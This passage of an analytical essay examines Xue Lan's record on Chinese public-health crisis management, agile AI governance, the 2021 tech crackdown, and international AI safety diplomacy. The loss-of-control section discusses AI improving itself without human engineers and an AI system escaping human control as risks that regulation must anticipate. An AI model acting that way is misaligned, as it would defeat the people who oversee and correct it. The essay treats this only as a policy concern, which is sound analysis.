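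A satisfaction survey also cannot show whether quarantine worked, because that depends on how many people would have fallen ill without it and what preventing those illnesses cost. Testing and monitoring alone cost nearly 400 million yuan and expanded the surveillance network to 411 laboratories, according to Xue and Zeng's chapter on the response measures. A fifth of the disease control staff opposed so large an expansion, saying that a few representative sites would be enough and that the larger network would be unsustainable once the epidemic ended.

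Xue and Zeng concluded that future measures should be more sustainable, comprehensive and fair. They also thought that some rules needed changing, such as the requirement that a higher authority confirm diagnoses, which almost 40% of the staff considered unnecessary. The interviews with WHO officials may be the most useful part of the evaluation, because the officials had less reason to soften their criticism. They thought that China had been slow to move from containing the virus to limiting its harm, that its hospitals would struggle in a severe epidemic, and that the government had not guided the public well at the start, when much was still uncertain.

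### COVID-19 as a test

Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. China had built its online reporting system to catch this kind of outbreak, but the system did not catch this one in time. According to Caixin's *Why ‘Smart’ Covid-19 Virus May Be Here to Stay* (2020), Shao Yiming, a senior virologist at the national CDC, blamed faulty assumptions and weaknesses in the direct reporting system, and said the CDC lacked the resources for a country of China's size. Shao had no obvious motive to criticise a system his own agency ran, though an agency's experts will usually ask for more resources.

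Zhang and Gao (2021), of Renmin University in Beijing, found in *Evaluation of China's public health system response to COVID-19* that the system issued too few alerts, reported inefficiently to higher levels of government, and did too little to reward or punish officials for their work on prevention. The paper is a review of literature and reports, and it credits traditional Chinese medicine with reducing the virus's drug resistance, so it is not strong evidence on its own. But its point about incentives fits what the mayor of Wuhan said on state television in January 2020, that a local government could release information about the outbreak only once it had authorisation. Connecting hospitals to Beijing by computer does little to improve reporting if doctors' superiors decide what is reported.

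The blame does not lie with Wuhan alone. In a speech published that February, Xi Jinping said he had given instructions about the epidemic on 7 January to the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. Xinhua's report of that meeting did not mention the disease, as Luo Siling noted in *周雪光專訪* (2020), a BBC Chinese interview with the Stanford sociologist Zhou Xueguang. If Xi's account is right, the warning had reached the top leadership almost two weeks before the public learned, on 20 January, that the virus spread between people. Zhou's research describes a deep conflict in Chinese government between central control and effective local rule. Local officials can act early only if the centre gives up some control over them.

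Wang Shaoguang, from Xue's own school, severely criticised China's record on prevention in *筑牢疾控体系* (2020). He identified four crises in the country's disease control system over seventy years and concluded from each that China suffers when it drifts away from putting prevention first. He put the losses from COVID-19 an order of magnitude above those from SARS, with deaths in the thousands instead of the hundreds. A party programme for think tanks helped fund the article, so the party evidently found this much criticism acceptable.

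Xue's own assessment was milder. In *Public Health Emergency Command System of China* (2021), he and six co-authors, among them Zhong and Lu, drew on published literature to compare the command systems for SARS, H1N1 and COVID-19. They judged that the system had played an important part each time and had kept improving, and they called the COVID-19 response a major strategic achievement. But they also found many problems in the system's leadership and operation. They recommended a better joint mechanism between departments, stronger emergency law, a larger role for expert advice, and a clearer division of powers and duties between the centre and local governments. Each recommendation implies a fault, and the faults implied by the last two are close to what went wrong in Wuhan. A clearer division of duties will not help much, however, if an official's promotion still depends on superiors who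 dislike bad news.

The episode is good evidence for the argument that responding late is far worse than responding early. It also closely fits the 2016 paper with Lu, since the plans, institutions, procedures and law were all in place and the early warning still failed, much as one would expect where accountability was weak and leadership divided. It gives weaker support to the 2003 thesis about transition. Transition may help explain why officials in Wuhan kept quiet, but rich and stable countries with no transition under way also handled COVID-19 badly, and some lost far more people in the first year than China did.

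Lu and Xue had counted the lack of unified leadership as an obstacle, but unified leadership had mixed results during COVID-19. After Beijing took over in late January 2020, it used the joint mechanism first set up for H1N1 to coordinate the ministries, according to *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*. The country brought the first wave under control within about two months. In *Unprecedented Challenges, Familiar Paradoxes*, an essay written that spring, Yang (2020) listed centralisation against decentralisation and expertise against politics among the tensions in the response, and both later became worse. Containment had lasted about ten weeks in 2009, and the WHO officials in Beijing had thought China was slow to end it even then. For COVID-19 it lasted until December 2022. The disease was much deadlier than the 2009 flu, so there was a strong case for containing it until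 people had vaccines. But the government kept the policy for more than a year after most of the population had been vaccinated, then dropped it with little preparation, when many of the oldest people had still not had a full course.

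## Agile governance and the risks of AI

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 podcast interview with Xue, Kuo gave the example of cars, which came before the rules of the road. Xue replied that AI is still a special case. New frontier models, the most capable ones, now appear every few weeks. AI also affects almost every part of daily life and the economy, while biotechnology affects only some sectors.

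A regulator normally reviews the evidence, drafts a rule meant to leave no gaps, consults experts and companies, and takes the draft through a formal procedure. If that takes two years, the rule will fit the AI systems of two years ago.

Agile governance is Xue's answer, although he did not coin the term. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* defined it in 2018 as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", which is too vague for an official to act on. Xue and Zhao Jing applied the idea to emerging industries in their 2019 article, and by 2026 Xue was explaining it as three practical principles. Governments should act quickly, accept that their rules will have gaps, and fill those gaps later. Regulators and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together. Regulators should also avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to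 the public interest.

The last rule exists in two versions, both from a panel in Washington in April 2026. In the spoken version, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue advised against heavy punishment "when it may not work". His institute's text, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), instead has "when nudge may work", where a nudge is a light measure such as a warning. The written version is a real policy because it calls for something lighter even where a fine would also work, whereas the spoken version rules out only useless penalties, which hardly anyone would defend.

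Cooperation is attractive because companies usually learn about a new risk before the government does. But a regulator that depends on companies for information may start to see risks as they do. Xue's own reported seat on SenseTime's board shows how close the two sides can get.

Xue distinguishes agile governance, which is about how to write and enforce a given rule, from adaptive governance, which is about building a body of rules step by step from experience, without one comprehensive law. A country with a single AI law that parliament revised every six months would have agile governance but not adaptive governance. If it instead issued a series of narrow rules and took five years to draft each one, its governance would be adaptive but not agile. Xue says China does both.

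### A forerunner in the coal mines

Before writing about agile governance, Xue and Zhao studied how Chinese governments already made decisions in a hurry. *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation* (Xue and Zhao, 2018) describes leaders who, under public pressure, skip the usual comparison of options and announce a general policy with ambitious targets. Lower governments then bargain over the details while carrying it out. This differs from a policy experiment, which planners usually design in advance to compare options, and from a crisis decision, which officials carry out at once.

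They studied the case of coal mining in Shanxi province, using documents and interviews with 27 officials and 10 mine owners. In 2004, after an accident killed 36 people, the governor struggled to find out who owned the mine. The province began charging owners for clear mining rights, believing that owners with secure rights would invest in safety. The accidents continued. After one killed 105 people in December 2007, a later governor reversed the policy and planned to merge small mines into large, mostly state-owned companies. His successor, relying largely on his own judgment, raised the minimum size of a mine from 300,000 to 900,000 tonnes a year and promised to cut the number of mines from 2,840 to 1,000.

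County governments then negotiated over who would merge with whom and tried to keep as much coal revenue as they could. By the end of 2012 there were 1,053 mines, close to the target, but the six big provincial companies held about 45% of capacity instead of the planned 75%. The death rate fell from 0.423 per million tonnes in 2008 to 0.036 in 2014, but it had already fallen from 1.85 in 2000, so the mergers may explain only part of the decline.

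The paper is a forerunner of the first rule of agile governance, to decide fast and correct later, but not of the other two. County officials bundled bad mines with good ones so that buyers had to take both, a practice known as "forced marriage". They also used the police and the courts to pressure small owners, nearly all of whom had a record of illegal production.

Correcting the first policy also hurt owners who had paid for mining rights under it. A few years later they had to give up those rights at a price the government set, usually below the market price. Xue and Zhao admitted that a rushed decision may be a bad one, and that flexible implementation can limit the damage but also weaken a good policy. They added that the Chinese public often cares more about a bold announcement than about what the government does next. That explains why leaders act fast but doesn't show that their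 decisions are good.

### From the 2019 principles to the 2023 measures

The Expert Committee's principles of June 2019 made agile governance an official phrase. In the English translation, DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), the eighth principle, agile governance, calls for finding and resolving risks, improving governance throughout the life of an AI product, and studying the future risks of more advanced systems. It does not mention incomplete rules or light penalties, which were part of Xue's later, fuller account. The other seven principles are harmony with human values, fairness, inclusivity, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, and open collaboration.

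The eight principles are not legally binding, and critics can fairly ask what they are for. Xue knew that they were not enough, as his 2020 remarks to Dou on users' data showed. In 2021 China passed a Personal Information Protection Law, which the state can enforce. Xue presents the principles as one layer of a system that also includes general laws, rules for particular technologies, and companies' safety commitments, which leading Chinese AI firms updated in 2025.

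The objection therefore applies to the principles and the company commitments, but not to the whole system. It matters most for the most serious risks. The general laws that Xue listed in Washington cover personal information, data security and cybersecurity. None of them is mainly about losing control of an AI system, so managing that risk depends more on voluntary commitments.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, which Xue cites as the country's response to large language models, are the best example of agility in a binding rule. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final measures in July. After public comment, it exempted systems that companies had not offered to the public and dropped the draft's own scale of fines. The measures fit all three of Xue's rules, though the government also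 had economic reasons to regulate AI companies lightly that year. Ten ministries have since issued separate interim measures that cover AI services that behave like a person and limit the intimacy they may offer children.

According to the journal article *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, agility has become the consensus idea in Chinese AI governance, but officials still lack practical guidance on it. The article proposes sorting AI applications by type and matching each type with suitable policy tools. This would help with the main difficulty in Xue's third rule, which is knowing in advance where a nudge will be enough.

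### The 2021 crackdown on technology companies

The hardest case for Xue's account of Chinese regulation is the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020 and peaked in 2021. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the sale of shares in Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. Kuo suggested to Xue that either the agile model had failed or this was "agility of a different kind".

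By Xue's own rules, the campaign was mostly a failure. The authorities moved fast once they started, but only after letting the platforms grow for years. They treated the companies as opponents and imposed very heavy penalties. Xue's exception for clear danger to the public interest could cover some of this, since Ant's lending may have threatened the financial system. The exception would be much harder to apply to the whole campaign, and if it did apply, companies could never rely on light regulation.

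The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies how China regulates its technology companies, argues that the regulatory system itself produces this pattern of delay and then force. According to the HKU Bulletin (2022), she thinks top-down decisions, regulators with narrow interests and compliant companies produce results that "tend to favour agility over stability". She sees the same pattern in the response to COVID-19 in Wuhan. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she said the crackdown had produced few if any benefits and seemed to have entrenched the largest firms. The interviewer put the companies' losses at more than $1 trillion in market value.

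Zhang uses "agility" to mean only speed and the freedom to change course, both of which Chinese regulators have. Xue's version also requires cooperation and restraint. The crackdown came after his committee had published its principles, so his call for these evidently did not hold the state back. Officials softened the 2023 measures, which suggests they had learned something by then, but one lenient rule is weak evidence that they would show restraint again when a company displeased them.

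### Loss of control

In an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Xue divided the risks of AI into three kinds: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He considers loss of control the most worrying. He said the first two had already begun to appear but the third was only starting, because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale. His view of technology as part of a sociotechnical system shapes this assessment, since AI cannot disrupt institutions that hardly use it.

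He told the newspaper that people might treat AI as a partner but must keep "ultimate control" and never hand over value judgments. He was especially worried that AI could go on improving itself without human engineers, because nobody would then know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He described this danger when the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, but he did not answer the question.

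Xue has endorsed stronger language elsewhere. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on Xue's committee, counts him among the backers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

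These views are hard to reconcile with agile governance, which relies on correcting mistakes later. A government can fix a badly drafted rule on fake videos next year, but it may not get the chance to correct a mistake that lets an AI system escape human control. Xue's exception for clear danger does not solve this, because the danger may not be clear until control is lost. Waiting for complete rules would be no better, since they too could come after the disaster.

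Xue does not apply agile governance to this risk, because a stage that "must be avoided" is a limit set in advance, not a rule to revise after seeing what happens. The Science paper describes one way to combine the two approaches. Governments would write strict requirements beforehand, which would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. The rules would stay flexible, but officials would make the hard decision early, while they could still make it calmly. Xue did not tell People's Daily who would decide that a company had come too close to the limit, or how they would know. These questions are already practical. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said at the Washington panel that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code and are trying to automate AI research itself.

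### The Capitol Hill panel

The American senator Bernie Sanders held the panel on 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). Xue and Zeng joined from China, and the other speakers were Krueger and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Krueger put the risk of human extinction or something similar above 50% if governments did nothing, and Tegmark thought it was likely to be much higher than 20%. Sanders asked Xue about institutions instead, and Xue gave no probability.

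Xue said that international efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem, and a political rivalry that keeps the main AI powers from cooperating. He said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as in an AI race, because a disruptive invention elsewhere could change which companies lead. He argued that no country is safe unless all are, and proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries gain access to AI.

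Criticism came quickly, mostly from people who objected to the meeting itself. Pekingnology, which published the transcript so readers could judge the remarks for themselves, quoted Fox News as saying Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". In an editorial, The Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and noted that the two Chinese academics wanted to involve the United Nations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

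The Post's description does not fit Xue well, because he listed the UN's efforts among those that were not working well enough and mainly proposed that the two countries work together directly. One could answer Bessent from Xue's remarks by arguing that a shared danger gives both sides a reason to agree on a standard. That is true of an accident that would harm everyone, but less true of a safety rule that slows one side more than the other. Xue's weakest point is verification, because he did not explain how either country would check that the other was keeping its promises.

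His idea of a race among companies is also only a partial answer. In the People's Daily interview, he said perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. If so, the companies in his global race will mostly come from these two countries for some time, and their governments will treat it as a national race.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump nevertheless agreed in May to an official AI dialogue, according to Xue's October 2026 article. He expected an early priority to be a system for the two governments to notify each other of risks in frontier models. This goal is modest, but it requires little trust, because a government can warn of a dangerous capability without revealing how to build it.

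### The new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xue told People's Daily that anyone who thought WAICO might replace the UN in some areas was completely mistaken. In his view the UN has legitimacy, because it has 193 members and can shame a country that ignores its decisions, while WAICO can turn ideas into action.

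Xue set out this argument more fully in October, after eight more countries had joined. He wrote that global governance lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act. The UN is slow, the AI summits cannot bind anyone, and companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. He wanted WAICO to start by getting countries to recognise each other's safety tests and by training people to use open-source models. Its first working groups would deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

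Safety testing is a sensible place to start, since two countries can now test the same model without being able to check their conclusions against each other's. But tests of frontier models will be of little use unless the American companies that build many of them take part. WAICO also adds another body to a system that Xue considers too fragmented. He criticised India for planning its own AI safety network for developing countries, but called China's new organisation an important step towards solving the problem.

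Xue saw part of the difficulty. He asked how the UN would recognise technical standards written elsewhere and how agreements between great powers would become rules for everyone. Without answers, he warned, dividing the work would only make the fragmentation worse. He concluded that governments should quickly turn what they have agreed into mechanisms they can run, check and extend, rather than look for a perfect plan. This applies agile governance to diplomacy, although a treaty between rivals is much harder to revise than a ministry's interim measures.

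### Speaking in Washington and in Beijing

Xue advises the state whose policies he describes, so what he tells different audiences is worth comparing. In Washington he said that governance always has to play catch-up and that China's system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", but he named no particular failure.

Three months later he told People's Daily that no other country was as proactive as China in guiding AI, and that China quickly brings in laws when a problem emerges. He praised the "vision and foresight" of Xi's approach and said that the party continually adapts and is particularly good at learning. He had told the senator that China and the United States had common interests, but now he saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present. The interviewer invited praise, and few Chinese professors would have refused it in that newspaper. In Washington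 he had reasons to sound modest and cooperative, so neither account is simply his private opinion.

The October article is closer to the People's Daily interview. In it, Xue accused technologically leading countries of using the language of governance to disguise a technology blockade. He also accused the European Union of retreating by delaying its rules for high-risk AI until the end of 2027, but did not criticize China. His complaint that some countries stretch the idea of national security too far follows Xi's speech in July, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

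His views on risk changed much less. He told both audiences that AI moves faster than governance and that the world needs guardrails. Human control is also the official line. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. But Xue had joined the Science paper two years before that speech, and a ban on superintelligence goes further than Xi's call for AI to be "secure and controllable". There is therefore good reason to think Xue's warnings about AI are his own, but less reason to rely on his judgment of how well China's rules work.
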